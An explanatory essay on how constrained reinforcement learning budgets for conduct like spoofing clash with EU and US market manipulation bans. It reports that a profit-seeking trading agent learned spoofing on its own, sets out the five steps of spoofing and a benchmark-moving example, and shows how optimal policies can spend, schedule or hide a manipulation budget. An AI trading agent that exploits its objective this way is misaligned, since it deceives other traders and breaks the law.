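# Manipulation budgets in constrained reinforcement learning and the legal ban on market manipulation

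## How a learning trader is constrained and what counts as manipulation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many rounds shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. Researchers and firms use it in trading to decide when to buy or sell, and how much. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, called a cost, for conduct that the designer wants to limit. The program must then maximise its reward while keeping its cost under a ceiling. Market manipulation is, roughly, conduct that misleads other traders about supply, demand or price, or that pushes a price to an artificial level. If a firm trains a program for profit and makes manipulation the cost, the ceiling becomes a budget for manipulation, although market abuse law has no such budget.

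A profit-seeking program can learn to manipulate a market without its designer teaching or intending it. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) built a simulated stock market and trained an agent with profit as its only goal. The agent settled on spoofing (placing orders with the intent to cancel them) as its best strategy. The simulation included ten traders designed to predict prices from other traders' orders, which is the behavior that spoofing exploits, so we can infer little from the result about how often this would happen on a real exchange.

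### The trader as a Markov decision process

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the possible new states depend only on the current state and action, so the designer must include any relevant history in the state.

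The state of Byrd's trader is a handful of yes-or-no facts, such as whether it holds stock, whether it has unfilled orders, and whether selling now would meet its profit target. It has up to six actions: buy at once at the available price, offer to buy slightly below the current price, sell the holding, cancel all unfilled orders, cancel and replace them, or do nothing. The reward is the gain or loss in dollars when it closes a position, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange.

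A policy, written π, is the learned rule that gives the probability of the agent taking each action in each state. Training changes the policy to increase total reward. In that total, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and γ = 1 means no discounting. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, set γ to 0.99 for their trading agent, so a euro earned twenty steps later counts as about 82 cents.

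Their agent also shows that a reward of this kind has little to do with honesty. Its state is its inventory, the time and the price, and its action is the volume it trades at each of 21 steps. It must begin and end with no inventory, so it cannot profit just by holding something that happens to rise. In one training run, it learned to buy at each of the first 20 steps and sell everything at the last. Purchases in this simulated market push the price up, but doubling the size of a purchase less than doubles its effect, so a round trip can profit from the trader's own effect on the price. The learned strategy made money at intermediate volatility, but at high volatility price noise outweighed any gain. Economists call such a round trip "price manipulation" because of its expected profit alone, which is not the legal test. The result therefore shows that reward can lead an agent to trade for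 its effect on the price, but it does not establish that the agent committed an offence.

### Adding a constraint

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps all of this and adds a cost signal c(s, a) and a threshold d. In the form that Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use, with lighter notation, the problem is:

> maximise over π: E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]
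>
> subject to: E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

For a trader, sₜ is what the system knows at moment t (positions, unfilled orders, prices), aₜ is the order it sends or cancels, and r is profit. The cost c is 1 for an act of manipulation and 0 otherwise. Σ sums over the trading period, and E is the expectation, an average over everything random, including market movements and the policy's choices. Someone at the firm chooses d, the manipulation budget.

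Berducci and Grosu also use a cost of 1 or 0, because users then only have to detect a violation, not grade it. In their set-up an episode ends at the first violation, so they can read the expected cost as a (discounted) probability of failure. A trader can keep trading after spoofing, so in trading the expected cost is an expected number of acts instead.

Chen, Dong and Wang (2021), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, credit the classical theory of these processes to a 1999 work by Altman and list applications such as routing in telecommunication networks, hospital admissions and infrastructure maintenance. In problems like these, a moderate amount of the unwanted outcome is normal. A network that loses a few calls is still a good network, so it is sensible to look for the cheapest one that loses no more than a few.

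Research on safe reinforcement learning adopted the constraint along with the idea of tolerance. *Safety Modulation* (2025) describes the threshold d as "the maximum tolerance for safety violations", and *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "safety budget". The general form in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) allows several cost signals, each with its own threshold. A trading firm could thus cap its expected losses with one threshold and manipulation with another. Nobody would object to a positive threshold for losses, and the mathematics treats the threshold for manipulation the same way.

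### Spoofing, and moving a benchmark

Most modern exchanges keep an order book, a list of the current offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell, with their prices and quantities. Other traders read it for signs of where the price is heading. Spoofing feeds them a false sign. The United States' Commodity Exchange Act, which Byrd quotes, defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The version that Byrd programmed by hand, before letting an agent learn for itself, goes like this:

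1. The trader buys some shares, or already owns them.
2. It places bids for more shares slightly below the best current bid, where others can see them but nobody is likely to fill them.
3. Other traders take the bids for real demand and raise the price they are willing to pay.
4. The trader moves its false bids along with the market, keeping them near the best bid but never letting them execute.
5. It sells its shares at the higher price and cancels the bids.

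The trick also works in the other direction. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) describes a trader who places a large false order to sell, cancels it, and then buys at the lower price. According to *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025), the variants all involve large orders on one side of the book that trigger executions on the other.

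None of the five steps is suspicious by itself, since traders buy, bid, sell and cancel all day. Byrd compares two sequences of the same eight actions. Buying, placing three low bids, selling and then cancelling all three bids looks like spoofing. The same actions no longer look like spoofing when the purchase comes near the end and one bid is cancelled before the sale. A cost function c(s, a), which depends on one state and one action, can therefore detect spoofing only if the state contains the recent history of orders. Byrd's own detector, the trained classifier that labels the sequences, works on twenty actions at a time.

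Martínez-Miranda and colleagues avoid the difficulty by giving their agent ready-made manipulative actions. Besides "buy", the agent can choose "manipulative buy", a single action that represents placing a false order, cancelling it and buying. Tsaknaki and colleagues object that such a model assumes the mechanism of manipulation instead of letting the agent learn it. That objection is fair if we are asking what agents will discover, but the shortcut does no harm when we are asking what a constraint allows, and it keeps the arithmetic simple.

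A trader can move a benchmark without placing false orders. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), better known as the Market Abuse Regulation, defines a benchmark as a published figure that is regularly calculated from underlying prices or other values and that determines what a financial instrument pays or is worth. Suppose a trader holds a contract that pays 1,000 euros for every point of a share index at the close. Shortly before the close, the trader buys enough of the underlying shares to raise the published index by half a point, so the contract pays 500 euros more. The next day the trader sells the shares at a loss of, say, 200 euros, which leaves a profit of 300 euros from the distortion. Every order was genuine, in the sense that the trader wanted it to execute. The purchases are manipulation because of their purpose and effect.

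The two practices are much alike for a learning agent, since each is a series of ordinary actions that earns more than honest trading would. Profit doesn't show how the agent earned it, so a designer who wants to discourage either practice has to add a separate penalty.

### The prohibition beside the inequality

Market abuse law aims to protect the integrity of financial markets and investors' confidence in them, according to *Market Integrity* by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. In the recitals to the EU's regulation, legislators reason that market abuse prevents the full transparency that everyone needs in order to trade.

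The prohibition itself is Article 15, a single sentence. In the European Union's consolidated text of December 2024 its wording is:

> "A person shall not engage in or attempt to engage in market manipulation."

The United Kingdom's copy of *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014) has the same words. With c counting acts of manipulation and no discounting, the constraint on the learning trader is:

> E[ number of acts of manipulation ] ≤ d

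The plainest difference is that the inequality contains a quantity and the sentence does not. There is nowhere in Article 15 to put a d. (The regulation does have definitions and exceptions, but they settle which conduct is manipulation or falls outside the ban. They do not set an allowance for conduct that is inside it.)

The inequality also limits only an average, so a firm can satisfy it in expectation and still manipulate the market on a given day, which Article 15 prohibits. Engineers who use CMDPs know about this limitation. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), which is about chemical plants rather than exchanges, warns that the constraint does not prohibit individual violations and only keeps the expected cost below a certain value over many episodes.

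The ban also covers attempts, so a cost signal that registers only successful manipulation would undercount violations. It applies to "a person", which the regulation defines as a natural or legal person. A trained policy is neither, so the duty has to rest on the firm or the people who work there.

### The running example

A simple model of a trader is enough to compare the possible constraints. Each day, the trader either trades honestly or spoofs. The year has 250 trading days, and profits can be in any unit, such as thousands of euros.

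| Conduct | Profit per day | Cost per day | Profit over 250 days | Cost over 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest every day | 3 | 0 | 750 | 0 |
| Spoofing every day | 10 | 1 | 2,500 | 250 |

The firm sets the manipulation budget at d = 0.02 per day, which comes to an expected 5 acts of spoofing over the year.

Let p be the probability that the policy spoofs on a given day. Expected profit for the day is 3(1 − p) + 10p, or 3 + 7p, and expected cost is p. The whole CMDP shrinks to one line:

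> maximise 3 + 7p subject to p ≤ 0.02

Profit rises with p, so a policy that maximises it has a reason to use the budget and none to leave it unspent.

The figures are invented, and the example is simplified. Every day is the same, so the state plays no part. "Spoof" is a single ready-made action, as in the model of Martínez-Miranda and colleagues. Profit excludes fines. The cost signal is always right, which is the least realistic assumption because a detector has to infer manipulation from patterns of orders.

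The constraint also omits discounting, a simplification that brings it closer to the law than the textbook formula. With a γ of 0.99 per day, spoofing on the last trading day of the year would count only about 0.08 times as much in the constraint as spoofing on the first, so an agent could save its manipulation for December. There is no legal reason to give a December offence less weight than a January one, so γ is 1 throughout.

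With these numbers, the firm has stated in writing, in advance, that it accepts an expected five acts of spoofing a year, although the text of the law permits none. This raises two questions. The first is whether a budget d above zero has any standing in market abuse law, and how choosing one affects the firm's legal position. The second is whether it would be better to set the budget to exactly zero, limit the probability that any violation occurs, or rank compliance above profit so that no gain can offset a breach.

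## What an expected-cost budget permits

The firm in the running example limits its trader to an expected 0.02 acts of spoofing a day. The best policy under that limit spoofs with probability 0.02 each day. Expected daily profit is 3 + 7 × 0.02 = 3.14, or 785 over the year, compared with 750 for an honest trader. The firm accepts an expected five days of spoofing a year in exchange for the extra 35.

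Five is only an average. If the policy makes a fresh random choice each morning, the chance of getting through all 250 days without spoofing is 0.98²⁵⁰, or about 0.6%, so the chance of at least one act is 99.4%. The trader spoofs on more than five days in about 38% of years, and on ten or more days in about 3%. The policy satisfies the constraint in all of these years. (The firm's liability for those days is a separate, legal question.)

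### Why an optimal policy spends its budget

The result doesn't depend on the numbers. Suppose policy A has an expected cost below d, and policy B earns more but has an expected cost above d. A designer can blend them by picking one at random at the start of the year, choosing B with probability ε and A otherwise. The blend earns more than A on average for any ε above zero, and its expected cost stays within d if ε is small enough, so A was not optimal. An optimal policy can have an expected cost below d only if no other policy, however manipulative, would earn more.

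Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) prove in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that if an optimal policy stays strictly below a constraint, it remains optimal when that constraint is removed. For a trader with a manipulation budget above zero, this means that the budget changes nothing if honest trading is the most profitable conduct, and that the trader uses all of it if manipulation is more profitable.

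Some algorithms do this explicitly. Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold UCT*, describe a planning method that estimates, for each available action, which combinations of future reward and future cost are achievable. It then picks the two options whose costs lie nearest to the threshold, one below and one above, and mixes them so that, in the paper's words, the "cost budget" is "maxed out". The costlier option gets the probability

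> (threshold − lower cost) / (higher cost − lower cost)

which for the running example is (0.02 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.02. This is no flaw in the algorithm. A planner that left budget unused would be failing at the task as the designer specified it.

### The shadow price of manipulation

Another way to solve the problem is to remove the ceiling and charge the trader an amount λ for each act of spoofing, with a credit for the budget:

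> L(p, λ) = 3 + 7p − λ(p − 0.02)

This expression is the Lagrangian, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Chen and colleagues explain that fixing λ leaves an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve. Here spoofing earns 10 − λ after the charge and honest trading earns 3, so the trader should spoof every day if λ is below 7 and never if λ is above 7. At exactly 7, the two are equally good.

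The right multiplier is the λ that minimizes the most the trader can achieve. For λ up to 7, this maximum is 10 − 0.98λ, which falls as λ rises. Above 7, it is 3 + 0.02λ, which rises with λ. The maximum is therefore smallest at λ = 7, where both formulas give 3.14, the same profit as in the constrained problem. Chen and colleagues rely on a theorem by Altman that the two answers agree for CMDPs under standard conditions.

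So the shadow price is 7. If the firm raises the budget from 0.02 to 0.03 a day, expected profit rises by 0.07 a day. Over a year, that adds 17.5 in expected profit and 2.5 expected acts of spoofing. The shadow price stays at 7 until the budget d reaches 1. At that point the trader spoofs every day, and a larger budget adds no profit.

The connection between price and budget is called complementary slackness:

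> λ × (d − expected cost) = 0

At least one of the shadow price and the unused budget must be zero, so if the shadow price is positive, the policy has used the whole budget. A policy that uses two actions in the same state must also get equal value from both after subtracting the shadow price of any manipulation. Here, honest trading earns 3, and spoofing earns 10 − 7 = 3.

The optimiser therefore treats manipulation like any other input that has a price. At λ = 7, the trader does equally well by never spoofing, spoofing daily or anything in between, so the price alone doesn't determine how much manipulation takes place, and the budget selects 0.02. A small error in λ matters a great deal, since the trader spoofs every day at 6.9 and never at 7.1. Kurečka and colleagues criticise single-multiplier methods for this sort of instability, because unless λ settles quickly, the algorithm gathers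 its data under policies that are too risky or too cautious.

### Why optimal policies randomise

An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy. With a constraint, it may not. A trader who was honest every day would use none of the budget, and one who spoofed every day would use fifty times the budget, so the trader can reach exactly 0.02 only by mixing the two.

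The standard theorem, due to Altman, covers discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, K constraints and at least one policy that satisfies them, in the form that Zadorojniy and Shwartz give. Some optimal policy then has at most K randomisations, where a state in which the policy uses n actions counts as n − 1 randomisations. With a single constraint, some optimal policy takes one fixed action in every state except at most one, where it randomises between two actions. Other optimal policies may randomise more.

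*Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) gives a short counting proof of this for problems with a fixed number of steps. We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state at each step, which makes the CMDP a linear programme in these frequencies. If the programme has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible region. With S states, H steps and N constraints, a corner has at most HS + N frequencies above zero. Choosing one action for every state and step uses HS of them, which leaves at most N for second choices.

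A policy with a small average rate of manipulation can still manipulate with certainty whenever conditions are right for it. The trader example doesn't show this because it has only one state. Suppose instead that on 1% of days the order book is thin and spoofing earns 30 instead of 10. Spoofing then adds 27 to profit on a thin day and 7 on an ordinary day. The best policy spoofs on every thin day, which uses half the budget, and uses the rest to spoof on about 1% of ordinary days. It randomises only on ordinary days, as the theorem allows.

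The shadow price is still 7, because any additional budget would go to ordinary days. If the firm raised d to 0.03, the trader would spoof on about 2% of ordinary days and change nothing else. Zadorojniy and Shwartz prove in general that, with one constraint, only the optimal policy's mixing probability changes as the budget varies within a certain range.

The trader can also use the budget in ways other than randomising every day. Suppose the constraint limits the expected number of acts over the year to 5, and the policy can depend on the date. Then all the plans below are optimal.

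| Plan for the year | Expected acts | Expected profit | Chance of at least one act | Most acts possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoof each day with probability 0.02 | 5 | 785 | 99.4% | 250 |
| Spoof on every fiftieth day | 5 | 785 | 100% | 5 |
| Spoof on the first five days | 5 | 785 | 100% | 5 |
| Spoof on the last five days | 5 | 785 | 100% | 5 |
| Draw once in January: with probability 0.02 spoof every day, otherwise never | 5 | 785 | 2% | 250 |

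Plans like these also appear in the theory. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that, for long-run averages with one constraint, a round-robin policy with no randomness is optimal. Spoofing on every fiftieth day is a policy of this type. The single draw in January matches a result cited in *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) that one initial draw between two deterministic policies is enough when there is one constraint. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that some optimal policy stops randomising after a certain step.

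A trader that schedules five manipulations in advance therefore satisfies the constraint just as well as one that tries to be honest and lapses five times.

### How clean conduct offsets manipulation

The five plans are equivalent because the constraint adds up costs over time and then averages the totals over all possible outcomes. An agent can therefore manipulate at some times or in some outcomes and stay within the budget by behaving cleanly in others.

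An expected-cost budget lets the trader concentrate manipulation on a few days. Under the plan that spoofs on the last five days, the trader is honest for 245 days and then spoofs once a day. The firm's chosen rate of 0.02 acts a day implies an expected 0.1 acts over those last five days, but the plan has five. It is still feasible because the trader used none of the budget for the first 245 days.

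An expected-cost budget limits the average across histories. A history is one particular course of events, made up of the states that occurred and the actions that the agent took. With the single draw in January, 98 traders in 100 would be honest all year and two would spoof every day, for an average of five acts per trader. The two who spoof 250 times stay within budget only because the average includes honest years that they could have had but didn't.

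Kurečka and colleagues illustrate expected cost with a gamble that has a 50% chance of incurring a cost C. The gamble adds at least C/2 to the policy's expected cost, whether the agent wins or loses. This is correct for an expectation, but an agent that loses has incurred the full cost C, and the expectation counts only half of it because it averages in the outcome that didn't occur. The randomness can also come from the market. A policy might behave honestly in calm years, manipulate throughout a rare crisis, and still stay within the budget if crises are rare enough.

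**Through discounting.** The running example has no discounting, but the usual form of a CMDP does, and it makes late violations cheap. Take γ = 0.99 per step and a ceiling of 0.02 on the total discounted cost. A policy that is honest until step 500 and then spoofs three times in a row, with certainty, has a discounted cost of

> 0.99⁵⁰⁰ + 0.99⁵⁰¹ + 0.99⁵⁰² ≈ 0.0195

which is under the ceiling. If a step is one minute of trading, step 500 comes after a little more than eight hours. From step 848 onwards, the policy could spoof at every step forever and still have a total discounted cost just below 0.02.

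Discounting shrinks late profits as well as late costs, so it doesn't automatically make delay attractive. If reward and cost have the same γ, one act at the start and 152 acts around step 500 have roughly the same discounted cost and profit. The optimiser therefore treats them as roughly equivalent, but a regulator would be unlikely to. Kurečka and colleagues' formulation lets the designer choose separate discount factors for reward and cost. If the designer discounts only the cost, waiting becomes strictly better.

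The meaning of the threshold also depends on how the discounted sum is scaled. Chen and colleagues multiply the sum by 1 − γ, which turns it into a weighted average. Saldi (2018) does the same in *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.02 on that average is equivalent to a threshold of 2 on the plain sum. A firm that mistakenly applied a plain-sum threshold to the average would multiply its manipulation budget by a hundred.

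Saldi also treats the long-run average cost, which is the limit of the average cost per step as the number of steps goes to infinity. This removes the bias towards early steps but introduces a worse problem, since any finite number of violations has a long-run average cost of zero. A trader could spoof five thousand times and then stop without using any of the budget.

**Across training episodes.** An agent that is still learning uses a different policy in each episode, and theorists want to bound how badly it does on the way. They usually bound two totals. One is regret, the reward that the agent loses compared with the best permitted policy. The other is constraint violation, and a common definition is

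> Σₖ (expected cost of policy k − d)

where the sum runs over training episodes and d is the budget for an episode. Episodes below the budget contribute negative terms, which cancel positive ones.

Suppose a trader trains for 100 episodes of one year each, with a budget of 5 acts per year and a multiplier that wavers around 7. In two episodes the multiplier falls slightly below 7 and the trader spoofs every day, exceeding the budget by 245 acts each time. In the other 98 it is slightly above 7, and the trader is honest and stays 5 acts below the budget. The total violation is 2 × 245 − 98 × 5 = 0, so this measure shows no net violation even though the trader has spoofed 500 times. Those acts harm nobody in a simulator, but they are real if the trader learns on a live exchange. Researchers can keep the episodes from offsetting each other by adding up only the positive excesses, which gives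 490 here, but this total still does not count the five acts that the budget allows in each episode.

A related group of models caps the total violation or the total cost during learning. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the learned policy need not satisfy any constraint. The environment may stop the process when the agent exceeds its budget, but the agent keeps the reward it has already collected, so it has an incentive to act unsafely.

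### Constraints that apply throughout the year

Two variants of the CMDP address some of this offsetting by checking costs during the process and not just once from the start.

McMahan and Zhu propose an anytime constraint. The accumulated cost must stay within a budget B at every moment, with probability one:

> P( for every k: c₁ + … + cₖ ≤ B ) = 1

Their motivating example is a car's fuel. A route that uses less than a full tank on average is useless if it sometimes empties the tank before the driver gets home. They show that policies designed for an expected-cost constraint can violate an anytime constraint by an arbitrarily large amount.

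With B = 5 for the trader, the stricter constraint rules out the single draw in January, which can lead to 250 acts, and spoofing each day with probability 0.02, which exceeds five acts in 38% of years. It still allows the three plans with fixed dates, which earn the same 785. In this example, the constraint therefore doesn't reduce the firm's earnings, and it raises the chance of at least one act from 99.4% to 100%. It limits the worst year to five acts, but the trader is certain to commit all five.

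McMahan and Zhu prove that randomising gives no advantage here, because for any randomised policy there is a deterministic one that earns at least as much and whose accumulated cost is no higher. The policy does have to track the cost so far, since otherwise the agent must either be overly careful or risk exceeding the budget. McMahan and Zhu therefore add accumulated cost to the state and solve the result as an ordinary MDP.

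In general the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. It is hard for the same reason as the knapsack problem, with rewards as the items' values and costs as their weights. This difficulty disappears when every act costs exactly 1, as in the running example, because the accumulated cost over a year can take only 251 values.

Under an anytime constraint, profit is also no longer a smooth function of the budget, so a constant shadow price no longer describes the trade-off. Under an expected-cost constraint, each additional 0.01 of annual budget adds 0.07 to annual profit. Under an anytime constraint, a trader with a budget of 0.99 can't carry out any act and earns 750, the same as with a zero budget. At B = 1, profit jumps to 757.

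Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, turn from past costs to future ones. Their constraint applies after every history h that can occur. If h ends in state s, then

> E[ discounted cost from now on, given h ] ≤ θ(s)

where θ(s) is a limit that the designer chooses for that state. The idea is that what remains of a process should meet the same standard as a process that starts afresh. An ordinary CMDP gives no such assurance, because it evaluates the constraint only from the initial state.

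We can adapt this to the running example by dropping the discounting and setting the limit at 0.02 times the number of days left. The plan to spoof on the last five days now fails, because on day 246 its expected future cost is 5 and the limit is 0.1. The single draw also fails. Once the trader has spoofed on day 1 under that plan, it is certain to spoof on the remaining 249 days, so its expected future cost is 249 and the limit is 4.98. Each history has to meet the limit by itself, so one with little spoofing can no longer offset one with a lot. In the discounted version, waiting until step 500 fails too, because the three acts have a cost of 2.97 measured from that step and the limit is 0.02.

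Spoofing with probability 0.02 each day, however, satisfies the inequality. The expected future cost equals the limit exactly every morning, so the trader still earns 3.14 a day and has a 99.4% chance of spoofing at least once. The inequality has no term for past conduct, so any positive allowance in effect renews at each step. A trader that has spoofed ten times by the end of June is allowed the same expected number of acts in the second half of the year as one that has never spoofed.

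The limit set on day 1 covers the entire year and holds the expected total to five acts, so a policy cannot be designed to use the full allowance repeatedly. But the firm could solve the problem again partway through the year. After spoofing on the first five days, it could start a new calculation on day 6 with a limit of 4.9 further acts, and each calculation would satisfy its own constraints.

The subprocess model also changes what kind of policy the designer needs. Gan and Mandal show this with three states:

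1. The process starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and moves to s₃ whatever the agent does.
2. In s₃ the agent chooses action a, with reward 0 and cost 0, or action b, with reward 1 and cost 1. Then the process ends.
3. The limit on future cost is 0 in s₁ and 1 in the other two states.

A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so it must act the same way in s₃ whether the process began in s₁ or s₂. If it ever chose b there, the expected future cost at s₁ would be above 0, so it must always choose a, and it earns nothing. A policy with memory can choose a after s₁ and b after s₂. It satisfies every limit and earns γ/2 on average, since it collects a reward of 1 half the time, one step after the start.

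Finding even a nearly optimal stationary policy is NP-hard in this model, and it remains NP-hard if the policy may exceed each limit by a small fixed amount. Gan and Mandal prove this by encoding a logic puzzle as a decision process. A true-or-false assignment that satisfies all the puzzle's clauses corresponds to a policy with high reward, so an algorithm that could find such policies quickly could also solve the puzzle quickly.

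Policies with memory are easier to compute. Gan and Mandal's method computes, for every state, the set of reward and cost pairs achievable from there without breaking any later limit. While acting, the agent keeps a single target pair, which summarises the relevant past, and updates it at each step. For a fixed discount factor, the computation takes polynomial time and gives a policy whose shortfall from the optimum and violations of the limits are both as small as the designer wants.

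Spoofing on the first five days of the year satisfies both an anytime constraint, which counts past acts, and a subprocess constraint, which bounds expected future ones.

### Cost limits in safe reinforcement learning benchmarks

Positive budgets of about 0.02 are normal in constrained reinforcement learning. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that designers choose the threshold by hand, that it often needs a lot of tuning, and that it is usually above zero. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks used in their experiments, researchers commonly set the limit at 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. With a cost of 1 for each step on which the robot touches something it should avoid, that is a rate of 0.025 per step, slightly more than the trader's 0.02 per day.

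Ganai and colleagues consider such a budget insufficient for hard constraints like avoiding collisions. They also explain that a strict yes-or-no standard is difficult to apply to robots because, in a random environment, even the safest policy may have some chance of reaching an unsafe state. This is a reasonable argument for tolerating a few collisions in a simulator, but a weak one for tolerating spoofing. The trader in the running example can always trade honestly at zero cost, so it could have avoided every act that uses up its budget.

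## How absolute the legal prohibition is

The firm in the running example could object that the law is less strict than Article 15 suggests. Market abuse rules contain defences, exemptions and thresholds for prosecution, and regulators don't pursue some cases. If any of these amounts to an allowance for manipulation, a budget above zero might have some legal basis.

Neither the EU ban on market manipulation nor the American ban on spoofing allows even a limited number of manipulative orders. The apparent tolerances either take some conduct outside the ban or affect who punishes an offence and how severely. Lawyers can still argue at length about whether a particular order was manipulation, because the boundaries of the bans are vague.

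### The European definition

Article 12 of the European Union's regulation defines the manipulation that Article 15 prohibits. Legislators have amended the regulation five times, but both articles still have their original 2014 wording in the consolidated text of December 2024.

The main definition, in Article 12(1)(a), covers any transaction, order or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about the supply of, demand for or price of a financial instrument, or that holds, or is likely to hold, the price at an abnormal or artificial level. Article 12(1)(b) adds conduct that uses a fictitious device or some other deception and affects, or is likely to affect, a price. Further clauses cover spreading false information and manipulating benchmarks.

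Because "likely" is enough, a regulator doesn't have to show that anyone was misled or that the price moved. A false bid that other traders ignore can still be manipulation. If half of the trader's spoofs fail to move the price and the detector misses those, a budget of five expected acts a year allows ten.

"Likely" also brings into the definition the probability that an order will mislead the market. An order with only a remote chance of misleading anyone therefore falls outside Article 12(1)(a). This tolerance for small risks does not extend to the trader's 0.02, which is the probability that the policy places a misleading order in the first place. Once the false bids are in the order book, they are as likely to mislead as the bids of a trader who spoofs every day.

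Article 12(2) lists conduct that counts as manipulation, and one item deals with algorithms. It covers placing, changing or cancelling orders "by any available means of trading", including algorithmic and high-frequency strategies. The orders must have one of the effects described in Article 12(1)(a) or (b), and they must produce it in at least one of these ways:

- by disrupting or delaying the exchange's trading system;
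- by making it harder for others to identify genuine orders;
- by creating a false or misleading signal, in particular by starting or worsening a trend.

Again, the orders only need to be likely to do this. Byrd's hand-programmed strategy closely fits the last description. Another item covers buying or selling at the market's open or close in a way likely to mislead investors who act on the displayed prices. The earlier example of pushing up an index shortly before the close would be hard to defend under that clause.

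The ban on attempts is broader still. One of the regulation's recitals gives the examples of a trader whose technology fails and an instruction that nobody acts on. An attempt can therefore break the law even if no false order reaches the market, and a cost signal based only on the exchange's records would miss such an attempt.

### Exceptions to the European ban

The regulation gives traders a defence to Article 12(1)(a) if they establish that they had legitimate reasons and that their conduct conformed to an "accepted market practice".

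Only a national regulator, not a firm, can establish an accepted practice. The regulator approves it for a particular market after considering factors such as its transparency, its effect on liquidity and the risks to related markets. The regulator must notify ESMA at least three months before the practice takes effect, and ESMA then publishes an opinion on it. The approval extends to another market only if the regulator there also accepts the practice, and regulators must review each approval at least every two years.

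The defence applies only to Article 12(1)(a), so it does not protect conduct that also involves deception under Article 12(1)(b). Spoofing works by deceiving other traders about demand, so it will usually fall under both. A regulator also seems unlikely to approve a practice whose profits depend on other traders not knowing about it.

Article 6 exempts central banks and public debt managers from the regulation when they carry out public policy. Article 5 exempts certain share buyback programmes and certain purchases that support the price of newly issued securities.

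The exemption for buy-backs is the closest thing in the regulation to a budget. A company that buys large amounts of its own shares can push up their price, but the ban doesn't apply if the company discloses the programme in advance, reports its trades, buys only for one of a few listed purposes, and respects limits on price and volume. In Delegated Regulation 2016/1052, the European Commission set the volume limit at 25% of the average daily volume on the trading venue.

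So market abuse law can include a numerical limit when legislators want one. But this limit applies to shares that a company buys openly for a stated purpose, such as reducing its capital. False bids serve none of the listed purposes, so the exemption would not cover even one of them. The limit also applies to each trading day separately. A company that buys 40% of average volume on Monday can't make up for it by buying 10% on Tuesday, whereas a trader with an expected-cost budget can offset one day against another.

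### A single spoof under American law

In the United States, the ban on spoofing in futures markets comes from section 4c(a)(5) of the Commodity Exchange Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Prohibited transactions*. The section makes it unlawful for any person to engage in "any trading, practice, or conduct" on a regulated market that falls into one of three categories:

- (A) violating bids or offers, which means buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest available bid;
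- (B) showing intentional or reckless disregard for the orderly execution of trades during the closing period;
- (C) spoofing, or conduct "of the character of" spoofing.

There is no minimum number of orders or frequency in any of these.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the act, interpreted the section in *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013). Under this guidance, "even a single instance of trading activity" can violate the ban on spoofing if the trader had the prohibited intent.

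Repetition isn't part of the offence, but it helps to prove it. The CFTC explained that it would look at the market context, the trader's pattern of activity and how often the trader's orders were filled to tell spoofing from legitimate trading. It is hard to tell from one cancelled order why a trader placed it, but much easier from fifty, each withdrawn just after a trade on the other side.

Industry groups asked for a narrower ban when the CFTC consulted on the guidance. One energy company wanted an exemption for any order that had been exposed to the risk of execution, however briefly. Others wanted to exempt partly filled orders, or to require that the trader intended to manipulate the market. The CFTC adopted none of these proposals, but it confirmed that cancelling an order in good faith, as part of a genuine attempt to trade, is not spoofing.

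The 2013 guidance appears to still be in effect. The CFTC has withdrawn other interpretations, including one on digital assets in the Federal Register's *Withdrawal of Interpretive Guidance* (2025), but there is no sign that it has withdrawn this guidance. A federal court quoted it in *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al*.

Losing the guidance would change little. The CFTC noted in 2013 that the statutory ban takes effect without any further rules. When the agency settled a spoofing case in May 2026, it relied on the statute and court decisions and didn't cite the guidance in its order. Without the guidance, a firm could argue that one spoof isn't enough to violate the ban, but it would have to base that argument on a statute that prohibits "any" such conduct.

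### Serious cases and frequent patterns

EU criminal law does have a threshold. Directive 2014/57/EU requires member states to make market manipulation a crime "at least in serious cases and when committed intentionally". A recital lists what makes a case serious, including a large profit, a large price change or great damage to the market. It also lists manipulation by someone who works in the financial sector, which would cover most people who run a trading algorithm.

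The threshold sets the minimum that national criminal law must cover, and a country may criminalise less serious cases as well. Manipulation below it still breaches Article 15. Under Article 30 of the European Union's regulation, national regulators must have the power to impose administrative sanctions for such breaches, unless national criminal law already covered them by July 2016. The seriousness of the manipulation therefore helps determine whether a manipulator faces a prosecutor or a regulator.

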